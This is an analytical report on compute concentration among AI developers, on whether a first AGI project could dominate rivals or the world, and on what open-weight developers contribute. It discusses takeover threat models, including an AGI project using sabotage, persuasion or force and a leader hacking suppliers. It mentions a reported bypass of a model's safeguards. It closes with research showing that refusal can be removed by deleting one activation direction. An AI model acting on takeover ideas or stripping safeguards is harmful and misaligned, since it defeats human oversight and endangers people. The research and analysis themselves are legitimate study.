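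The largest data centres also serve different developers. In November 2026 the biggest was Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, used by Anthropic, which could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its chips. xAI's Colossus 2 could supply 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, could supply 824, a little more than the city of San Diego uses on average. About a fifth of these estimates are probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), so the order of the three is uncertain. The order is also unlikely to last, because the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin with 2,263 megawatts by 2028.

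Few companies can afford to compete at this scale. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025, Quartz (2026) reported. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the big cloud and internet companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, though some, such as Alibaba, can also draw on revenue from their other businesses.

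### Compute for research and compute for customers

In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers and half for research and training. The final training runs for new models probably took less than half of the research and training compute. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and it found the same pattern at other laboratories.

A company's total compute can therefore be a poor guide to how much research it can do. If OpenAI still used half its compute for research at the end of 2025, it had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research. Google DeepMind could have matched that with 55% of its own compute, Anthropic with 73% and Meta with 87%. xAI couldn't have matched it even with all of its compute. A trailing developer with few customers might run as many experiments as the company with the most chips.

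But customers also pay for the chips. A developer with few customers needs rich investors or a rich parent company, and may have to explain why it is spending billions on models that few people use. The leader can also move the chips that serve its customers to research. If OpenAI believed it was months from AGI, it could stop serving customers and roughly double its research compute, though it would lose most of its income. A developer that already used 90% of its chips for research could increase its research compute by only a ninth this way.

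Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may be unable to move this kind of compute to research. Including Microsoft's share might raise OpenAI's total compute by about 25% without giving its researchers any more to use.

Research automation makes the division less clear, because AI systems that do research also need chips. By October 2026, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers used was doubling roughly every month. At that rate, agents would soon compete with experiments for chips, which would hurt most if experiments turn out to limit automated research.

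### Why cheaper AI helps leaders and followers at once

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify 93% of the images in a standard test correctly, and in 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls in cost to better chips, which provide more operations per dollar, and better algorithms, which need fewer operations. Together these determine what the paper calls compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets for its money.

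Higher efficiency lets more developers afford any given level of performance (the "access effect") and gives each developer better performance from the same budget (the "performance effect"). The company with the biggest budget therefore reaches new capabilities first, even while others are acquiring its old ones.

For a simple example, suppose that a model's level is the logarithm of spending times efficiency:

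level = log₁₀(spending in dollars × efficiency)

Efficiency starts at 1, and each tenfold increase in either spending or efficiency adds one level.

| Developer's initial budget | Level at the start | Efficiency rises tenfold | The leader also spends ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, $1 billion | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Rival, $100 million | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Small developer, $10 million | 7 | 8 | 8 |

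At the start, only the leader can build a level 9 model. When efficiency rises tenfold, the rival can build one too, for $100 million instead of $1 billion. But by then the leader has reached level 10, so it is still one level ahead of the rival and two ahead of the small developer. If the leader also increases its spending tenfold, as large developers have tended to do over time, its lead over both grows by one level.

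Followers catch up if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can no longer improve them much. But Pilz and colleagues point out that a small advantage can be worth a great deal where models compete directly, as in financial trading. An early leader might also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, because its model has become cheaper to run or because other products depend on it.

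### How much of a lead comes from compute

The example assumes that every developer is equally efficient. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested how far this is from the truth. They collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression splits each score into parts:

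log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The period term measures progress that the whole field shares, the developer term measures a company's usual efficiency, and the model term is whatever the other two don't explain.

For the best models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. The top score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold. Shared progress over the period improved performance only as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have.

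Private methods mattered more for small models. Microsoft got as much from its compute as a typical small developer would have got from 61 times as much, while DeepSeek's figure was 2.3. Some of this advantage may come from distillation, since the developer term includes any benefit from training on a stronger model's outputs. Microsoft has never held first place, so skill at making small models evidently isn't enough to take the lead. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

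Their figures are less informative about a race between companies with similar amounts of compute. The comparison between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 shows why the best model of 2025 was better than the best of 2023, but it doesn't explain why one company is a few weeks ahead of another. By the regression's estimates, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all roughly 9 to 13 times as efficient as small developers, but the margins of error are far too wide to rank the three.

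The compute figures for closed models are also doubtful, because they are an outside website's estimates. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 60 times Epoch AI's speculative figure for the later and better GPT-5. Compute was still the main cause of frontier progress when Mertens and colleagues left these estimates out. The study also excludes reasoning models, and adding ten of them made frontier progress depend somewhat less on compute.

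The ranking of the leading companies doesn't closely match how much compute they have. Anthropic took first place from OpenAI in June 2026, though six months earlier it had only about two thirds as much compute. Google DeepMind had nearly as much as OpenAI but has rarely led. Meta had almost as much as Anthropic, but its best model in July 2026 was seven months behind. A developer apparently needs a great deal of compute to compete for first place, but something else determines which of the developers with enough compute leads. Good models also help developers get more compute, which explains part of the link between the two. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helped it pay for more chips.

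#### Whether better methods help large developers more

Compute and methods are harder to separate if some methods work best at large scale. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by training small models with various improvements removed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain at that size.

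The exception was the transformer, which replaced an older network design, the LSTM. It was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest standard of performance and 29 times at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this gain to 2023 levels of compute and added the gain from a better balance between model size and data. They found that these two changes account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. All the improvements combined would have increased efficiency over 3,000-fold for a developer at the frontier, but only about 20-fold for one training tiny models.

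This rests on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters. It also can't explain much of the present gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek, because both already use transformers. But it could matter for the next big improvement. If a new design works well only in large experiments, a company with plenty of research compute is more likely to discover it, and rivals with less compute might not be able to test it even if they heard a rumour.

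### Whether small budgets catch up

Neil Thompson, who worked on both of those studies, is also an author of the best-known argument that compute will stop mattering so much. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a standard formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. Because the exponent is small, each further reduction in loss takes far more compute than the last.

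"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares a leader that increases its spending 3.6-fold every year with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000. Both start with the same budget, and both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. With these assumptions, the gap in loss between their models grows to 0.20 after a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years it is 0.09, although the leader is spending about $340 million and the other developer $1,000.

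The formula assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning, which can teach skills that nobody wrote down. In their evidence from real models, the best model in a fixed price range had come much closer to the best model overall, but the gap for models of a fixed size looked constant or even growing.

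A small difference in loss could also make a large difference in what a model can do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, shows that whether it does depends on how one measures capability. Models trained on small budgets always catch up eventually if the measure has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, but the gap can last forever if there is no maximum.

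A small difference in accuracy can make a large difference in the length of task a model can do. Suppose the leader's model makes a mistake on 0.1% of the steps in a task and a rival's on 1%, so their accuracy per step is 99.9% and 99%. The number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of making no mistake is about 0.69 divided by its error rate. That is 690 steps for the leader and 69 for the rival, so the leader can do tasks ten times as long. But a lead can also stop mattering once other systems are good enough for the task. The best chess programs are still improving, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a better program.

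Reaching AGI is like beating the chess champion in that a model only has to be good enough. If the argument is right, developers with small budgets should therefore reach AGI eventually. But the leader needs only a slight advantage at the time to get there first, and Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover prizes that depend on rank. At the rates in the "meek models" calculation, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would take about 20 months to reach the leader's present level, though it might be faster if it also copied the leader's methods. In a slow takeoff, a developer 20 months behind could still have plenty of time to affect what happens, but in a fast one it could be far too late.

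### What could change who has the compute

American export controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers use weaker Nvidia chips designed to comply with the rules, Huawei's chips, and computers they rent abroad. Some also obtain smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's totals for China leave out. At the same rates of progress as before, halving a rival's compute would set it back about six months. The delay would be longer if the controls also kept the rival from getting better chips each year. Fogelson and colleagues expect such controls to only delay a rival if performance has a maximum, but to sustain a lasting gap if it doesn't.

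A shortage of electricity, or of the memory that AI chips need, would affect every developer, but it would be hardest on small ones that rent chips by the hour. Companies with long contracts or, like Google, their own chips would cope more easily. By May 2026, OpenAI's Stargate programme had about seven gigawatts of planned capacity, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Local power grids may not be able to supply such sites on time. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May.

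A long shortage might nevertheless help followers, because the leader couldn't keep increasing its compute so quickly. Epoch AI calculates that once the largest developers are using most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the industry more than doubled its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If they can't, the leader would stay ahead but its lead would stop growing, which makes the third column of the invented table more realistic than the last one.

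Compute can also move quickly between developers. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equals about a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 and half of what xAI was using. Transferring it would have raised Anthropic's advantage over xAI from about 2 to 1 to almost 5 to 1, if neither had added anything else. xAI is expanding Colossus 2, however, so its net loss may be smaller. A merger, or a joint project that pooled several developers' chips, could change the balance even more.

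A company that owns chips has some power over the laboratories that rent them. Anthropic gets much of its compute from Google, whose own laboratory competes with it, and Google could keep more chips for itself when a contract ends. Google would then lose a very large customer, and Anthropic could look for chips at Amazon or elsewhere. But if chips were scarce and AGI seemed close, Google might value the chips more than the rental income.

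## Could the first developer to reach AGI shut out the rest?

Even if the leader reaches AGI and has enough chips to run it on a large scale, other developers' work becomes negligible only if the leader can stop them from reaching AGI too, or gets so far ahead that it no longer matters when they do. A lead of a few months might be enough if progress became extremely fast, but the leader would also need governments at home and abroad not to intervene.

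### Being first, profiting most and shutting others out

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient to enable the holder "to achieve complete world domination". A company that could do this would have a decisive strategic advantage even if it never used it.

A developer can be first without being able to shut out its rivals. OpenAI was first with a reasoning model, for example, but DeepSeek soon had a similar one. A developer can also earn more from AGI than anyone else while its rivals sell AGIs of their own. In both cases the rivals still affect prices, laws and what people use the technology for. The leader would make their work negligible only if it could prevent them from building AGI, or if its systems were so much better that theirs changed nothing.

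### RAND's model of economic dominance

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AGI would grow instead of fading. In Sytsma's terms, a leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead is self-reinforcing and the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time. Sytsma doesn't claim that such a leader could coerce anyone.

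The model has two competing economies. It tracks the gap in the quality of their AI (A), the gap in how widely they use it (D), and the gaps in hardware and capital. If chips are plentiful and investment responds quickly, the first two gaps change each year as follows:

change in A = pA + βD

change in D = ρA + qD

Normally p and q are negative, because followers copy technology and the leader's markets fill up. β measures how much wider use improves the leader's AI, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use.

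The lead grows if p is positive, meaning that better AI speeds up work on the next AI (an intelligence explosion). The lead can also grow without an intelligence explosion, if using AI produces data that improves it and the improvement leads to more use. This "development flywheel" widens the lead only if βρ is greater than pq. For example, suppose p and q are both −0.2, so that each gap would shrink by about a fifth a year if left alone. The lead then grows if β and ρ are both above 0.2, and fades if both are below 0.2.

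When chips are scarce, the leader can spend its extra income on more of them. It can then use more AI, learn more from using it and earn still more. The follower can't afford to expand as fast, so the shortage protects the leader.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that point, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income. The gap closed in about a fifth of the runs. In the remaining runs, it was still widening after 20 years, but the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's.

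These shares depend on the values Sytsma chose for p, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew p evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 1,942 reached the 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%) did. The result therefore depends mainly on whether AI progress feeds on itself, which is still an open question.

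The length of the head start mattered less than the strength of the feedback. Extending the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from about 42% to 60%, but hardly changed how often the gap closed. Strong feedback can turn even a short lead into a large gap in this model, and a long lead can still disappear if the feedback is weak.

Even with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap, though a shorter article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage* mentions that some runs took only three years. Followers would have years to respond. Sytsma tested a package of restrictions on the leader's chips and infrastructure, starting once its income was five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but only 12% of those with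 one.

The two economies in the model are countries or groups of countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all be on the winning side if the United States gained a decisive economic advantage over China, and they could still be competing with one another. The model is therefore better evidence about whether Chinese developers could be left behind than about whether one American company could shut out the others. It also leaves out alliances and accidents, and assumes that AI can replace human workers completely.

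### The first AGI project as a world government

*AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research group Forethought, describes a faster and more complete form of dominance. The first project to build AGI would have to decide whom the AGI would obey, and by default the project's own board would have the final say. If a large enough intelligence explosion followed, the project would soon have superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) while everyone else was still well behind.

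The project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It would in effect be the world's government, even if nobody had intended this.

Forethought doesn't put a number on "large enough". The intelligence explosion would have to be fast, last a long time and depend little on anyone outside the project. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but calls the note a work in progress and the list of powers speculative. The argument also assumes that the project can make its AI do what it wants.

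In KatjaGrace's discussion of Bostrom's book, Paul Christiano roughly estimated that a project with a $1 billion budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times as productive, and would produce a modest share of the world's output if it became 10,000 times as productive. Today's companies would start with larger budgets. OpenAI, with a compute budget of about $50 billion, would need roughly a 2,000-fold gain to match a world output of $100 trillion, if its output rose in proportion. It could need much less to defeat the world's armies, because an army uses only a small part of a country's output.

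### How quickly factories could follow

A superintelligence in a data centre would still need factories and power stations before it could build an army. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. People are also slow to adopt new technology. Smartphones took four years to go from 10% to 50% adoption. AI might shorten all of these times, but at today's speed a six-month lead would end before anyone finished a chip plant.

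Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, works out when a lead in AI could become economic dominance. Ordinary growth doesn't change the relative size of two economies that grow at the same rate. But if AI and robots can do all the work, output can pay for more workers, and a bigger economy may grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

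Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, k is a constant and t is time. An economy twice as large then grows at twice the rate. Suppose two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40 and grow at 6% and 4% a year. After ten years the larger one is 2.25 times the size of the other, after 15 years it is six times the size, and after 16 years it is 13.5 times the size.

Because the other countries could trade with each other, a country would need more than half of the world's output to outgrow them all this way. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks it could reach 70% if AI raised its share as much as the industrial revolution raised Britain's. But American companies would want to sell their AI to factories in Germany and elsewhere, so much of the new machinery would end up abroad, where others could copy it. Davidson therefore thinks the leading country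 could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

Kokotajlo disagreed in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that if only the leader had superintelligence, everyone else would be reverse-engineering its products at human speed. He also returned to his 2019 argument about military technology, that if progress is 100 times faster, a six-month lead is equivalent to a 50-year lead at the usual pace.

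Davidson accepted that six months could be a very large advantage in a takeoff that fast. He estimated that the leader would have about a million times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), perhaps like having 1,000 times as many researchers who were also much smarter and thought four times as fast. But he pointed out that software progress would eventually slow and rivals would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If industry still needed years to expand, those rivals would have time to catch up.

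By the end, they agreed that the leader could outgrow the rest if it had more than half of the world's useful physical capital within about six months of the slowdown. Davidson thought it was hard to know whether the stock of factories and robots could double in under three months. At that pace, the leader would have to build a chip plant at least ten times as fast as people do now. Kokotajlo thought there was between a 5% and 50% chance that superintelligent AI could develop something like nanobots in less than three months.

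Existing companies could also bargain for a share. ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on machines needed to make advanced chips, could wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, hack it, or pay its suppliers and staff to switch sides. He thought a single company might outgrow the rest of the world by selling software, drugs and films and spending the proceeds on materials for robots.

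But Kokotajlo abandoned one of his own examples, in which Israel was six months ahead and the United States had more than ten times as much compute, because he thought the United States would catch up fairly quickly. So even in his view, a six-month lead is not enough if a rival has far more compute.

### Whether a government would allow it

A private company's own government could stop it long before it controlled the world. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could quickly restrict a leading developer.

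On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who worked for Anthropic. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order didn't require a general shutdown. But Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, and kept its other models running.

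According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government believed someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reported that the warning came from Amazon.

Two weeks later the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

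So the government can stop a company from selling its best model within hours. But it didn't take Anthropic's weights or chips, and the order didn't cover research by American staff. A company using AGI only for its own research would lose little from a ban on sales, though losing its foreign researchers could slow it down. The government also had weeks of warning about Fable, because Anthropic had worked with it to test the safeguards before the launch. The government might know much less about a model that never left the company.

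Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government project to become a world government, because the company's own government starts with far more force and can monitor the company or take it over. Christiano made a similar point in 2014. He thought a dominant company was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with seizing everyone else's.

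But a company with superintelligence might not have to fight its government directly. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo compared such a company to the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with the help of local rebels. An AI could advise one side in a human conflict and end up in charge. Disease and hostage-taking also helped the Spaniards, so the comparison doesn't show that better technology alone would have been enough for them to win.

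Even a successful government takeover of the leading laboratory wouldn't necessarily make other developers' work matter. It would make a company less likely to rule the world, but the government could still do so. The government could use the laboratory's AGI to shut out foreign rivals, and it could close the other American laboratories or merge them into its project.

### Threats from other countries

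Other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts needed to make chips, unless the leading country gave them access to the model's weights. Forethought thinks such threats could preserve the balance of power, though they would work less well against an alliance that controlled the whole chip supply chain. Countries that feared a world government might also steal the weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project.

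Kokotajlo's argument that a small country could outgrow the world explicitly assumes that nobody attacks it or imposes a very strong blockade. Threats from rivals would be less useful if the leader got from AGI to superintelligence in a few months, because the rivals would have to notice, agree on a response and act before the leader could defend itself. In Sytsma's runs with an intelligence explosion, strong restrictions prevented the 100-fold gap about a quarter of the time if they began early, and half as often if they began at a five-fold gap.

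A country doesn't need AGI to bomb a data centre or withhold a machine part. Rival governments could therefore use the threat of sabotage to influence the winner, but not every trailing laboratory could. A trailing laboratory would add to the threat if its models helped its government hack or spy on the leading laboratory.

### If the leader holds back

A leader might have a decisive advantage and choose not to use it. For four years after 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. People in KatjaGrace's discussion disagreed about whether it could have. The Soviet Union had already survived losing huge areas and much of its industry to Germany, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it, in which case a war would have been risky and an American victory uncertain.

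The first AGI project might publish its model or hand the weights to political leaders, but Forethought stresses that this would be the project's own choice. Other developers would then matter only because the leader let them. The leader could also leave other countries' governments and businesses alone but prevent anyone else from building superintelligence, which would be enough to make rival AGI projects irrelevant. If it held back altogether, it might not get a second chance, since its rivals could catch up, as the Soviet Union did, while it waited.

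### How large a lead each argument needs

In Sytsma's model, a three-month head start can be enough for the leader to gain a 100-fold advantage, even though its technology may be only about 13% better when those three months end. But the leader usually also needs an intelligence explosion and around ten years. According to Davidson, the lead has to last until the leader has over half of the world's output or useful physical capital. The objection about factories therefore works against a six-month lead only if the leader needs longer to reach that share than its rivals need to catch up in AI.

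Kokotajlo's military argument depends on a lead equivalent to about 20 years, or 40 to be more cautious. The table converts three leads into progress at the normal pace. The first is hypothetical, and the other two are recent gaps between developers.

| Lead | If progress is 10 times as fast | If progress is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks (an invented figure for a very close rival) | 7 months | 6 years |
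| 4 months (the best open-weight models) | 3 years | 33 years |
| 7 months (Meta and xAI in July 2026) | 6 years | 58 years |

At ten times the normal pace, none of these leads is worth close to 20 years of normal progress. At 100 times, the gap between the leader and second-tier laboratories is worth more than even 40 years, but a three-week lead is still worth far less than 20. For a three-week lead to equal 20 years, progress would have to be about 350 times as fast as normal.

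The table assumes that the gaps don't shrink in calendar time, although they would if all developers sped up together. On these figures, the leading company is much more likely to be able to shut out open-weight and second-tier developers than to shut out its closest competitor.

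## What do trailing and open-weight developers add if they never lead?

A developer that never leads can still invent methods the leader uses, sell models cheaply, let outsiders study its models and give customers a fallback. It can also give dangerous abilities to people the leader would have turned away. These effects count as its contribution only to the extent that the leader or another company wouldn't have produced them anyway.

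### Methods that leaders adopt

Leading companies rarely disclose how they train their best models, so outsiders can't list everything these companies have borrowed. But OpenAI published a technical description of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, and several of the model's methods came from outside OpenAI.

OpenAI built its first GPT model in 2018 on the transformer, a design that Google researchers had introduced a year earlier in *Attention Is All You Need*. Without it, OpenAI might never have led. A company can therefore supply the winner's most important method and still fall behind. But Google was hardly a trailing developer in 2017, so this example doesn't show that companies far from the frontier often make such contributions.

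FlashAttention is a better example, because it came from a university. A transformer compares every fragment of a text with every other, so a text of 8,000 fragments produces a table of 64 million scores. Chips used to spend much of their time moving many such tables in and out of slow memory. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published a way to do the calculation in small blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory, so the chip never has to store the whole table. The method gives the same result, and it made training GPT-2 (a small OpenAI model from 2019) up to three times as fast. OpenAI used FlashAttention to train gpt-oss-120b.

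OpenAI would probably have managed without the work of Dao's group at Stanford. Two Google researchers had already published a related way to save memory in 2021, and any company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips had good reason to look for one. Dao's group may have saved the leaders some months of engineering. The same is probably true of YaRN, a method for letting models handle longer text, which the open-model group Nous Research and its collaborators published in 2023. OpenAI also used YaRN in gpt-oss-120b.

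DeepSeek's best-known training method, GRPO, has mainly helped other followers. In reinforcement learning, the training program has to know whether an attempt was better than expected. An older method trains a second large network to predict the expected score. GRPO, which DeepSeek published in 2024, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another:

advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

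If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and 4 of 16 are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the right answers more likely, without the cost of the second network. Alibaba and Mistral have both reported using GRPO. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether it uses GRPO, but it evidently had a method that worked, since it released o1 before DeepSeek had a reasoning model.

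Most big advances have spread from leading developers to trailing and open-weight ones, as o1's method did. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* compares the two kinds of model on six benchmarks and concludes that closed models lead.

A published method makes training cheaper for the leader as well as for trailing developers, so it doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between them. Trailing developers that publish their methods therefore probably bring AGI a little closer but do little to change who builds it.

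### What open-weight models cost and who uses them

Any company with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, measured how much customers save, using data from May to September 2025 from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models.

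Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones, yet they handled 80% of the tokens and took over 95% of the money. Open models had about 90% of the performance of the closed ones when they came out. They usually closed the gap within 13 weeks, according to Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*

Nagle and Yue then looked for customers who were using a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. They estimated that if all of these customers had switched, the market as a whole would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. This is the study's best-known figure, but it measures only potential savings. To estimate what open models actually saved, they calculated how much more the existing users of open models would have paid for closed ones. The total was between $350 million and $1.23 billion, at most a few per cent of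 a market they put at $35 billion or more.

Both figures are uncertain. OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market, and its customers are unusually willing to switch models. The $24.8 billion leaves out the cost of switching, which can be large for a company that has built its software around one model. Neither figure includes the value of new products that people build by training open models further, which could be larger than the direct savings.

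Use has grown very quickly since then. The table compares three measurements, though they come from two services and use slightly different definitions of open models.

| Period | Service | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | OpenRouter | 20% | Under 5% | Nagle and Yue |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
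| September 2026 | OpenRouter | 72% | 27% | Capgemini |

The middle row is from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The last is from a study by the consulting firm Capgemini, which Marchandon reported in November in *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*. Capgemini surveyed 500 executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion, and nearly six in ten planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. These are only plans, however, and in August Kulp reported in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (2026) that such models were "far from the norm" in large companies outside a few niches.

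Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, estimates that closed models from the leading developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, fell from 64% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. But total traffic rose so fast that theirs still grew nearly fortyfold. Much of what open models do may be work that nobody would have paid a leading developer to do.

The saving from open-weight models is hard to calculate because it depends on what customers would have bought without them. Capgemini found open-weight tokens 87% cheaper on average. If OpenRouter's customers had bought all of September's tokens at closed-model prices, they would have paid about 2.7 times as much. But they would surely have bought fewer tokens, and some would have chosen a cheap closed model. OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano cost a sixth of Vercel's average price per token in July, while DeepSeek's V4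 Flash cost a sixteenth. For a customer who would otherwise have used GPT-5-Nano, DeepSeek's contribution is the difference between those two prices, not the difference between DeepSeek's price and Claude's.

#### Whether open models make the leaders cheaper

Open models would save people much more if they also forced the leaders to cut prices. Carey writes in *Mozilla Report* that GPT-4-level performance now costs $0.40 per million tokens, down from $20 three years ago, and that Mozilla attributes the drop largely to open-weight models. But Mozilla promotes open-source software, and its explanation leaves out better chips and algorithms, which would have made the same performance much cheaper anyway. Competition among the leaders may also have lowered prices.

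Leading developers have faced some pressure on their prices. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model to a fifth of its previous price in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that customers might move to cheaper models, including open-weight ones, but a company has to list such risks whether or not it expects them to happen.

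The pressure on prices looks weak at the top of the market. In July the average Anthropic token on Vercel cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from everyone else, up from 3.4 times in June, and Anthropic still took 65% of the spending. The average price on Vercel fell that month because customers sent more work to cheaper models. With June's mix, the average would have stayed almost the same.

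Open models also have a smaller price advantage close to the frontier. DeepSeek R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview. Kimi K3 cost $15, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5, but it needed so many tokens that running a standard set of tests on it was only 57% cheaper, according to Taboga. K3 was also less than half as fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that, on a test of graduate-level science, open models offered the best value at low and moderate cost, while closed models made the fewest errors.

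OpenAI and Google also supply cheap open models, but the trailing developers may deserve some credit for these too, since Taboga describes the releases as partly a response to competition from DeepSeek and others. Conversely, if the accusations of distillation are true, the leaders deserve some credit for other developers' open models, which are then "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp", as *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* puts it. In that case, the open-weight developers mainly distribute the leaders' advances to people who couldn't otherwise afford them.

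The supply of open models may not last, either. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that a developer's short-term benefits from being open cover less than half of the cost. Developers that release open models must therefore expect a later reward, and one that stopped expecting it would have good reason to keep its next model closed.

### Research that needs the weights

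Someone who uses a model through an API sees only its inputs and outputs. A researcher who has the weights can also look at the numbers the network computes along the way (its activations), change them and see how the model behaves. The researcher can retrain the model, test whether its safeguards still work, and keep an exact copy so that others can repeat the experiment after the developer has moved on to newer models.

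In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this kind of access to find out how models refuse harmful requests. They gave 13 open-weight models a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and averaged each model's activations for each set. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of possible activations. Removing that direction from a model's activations mostly stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

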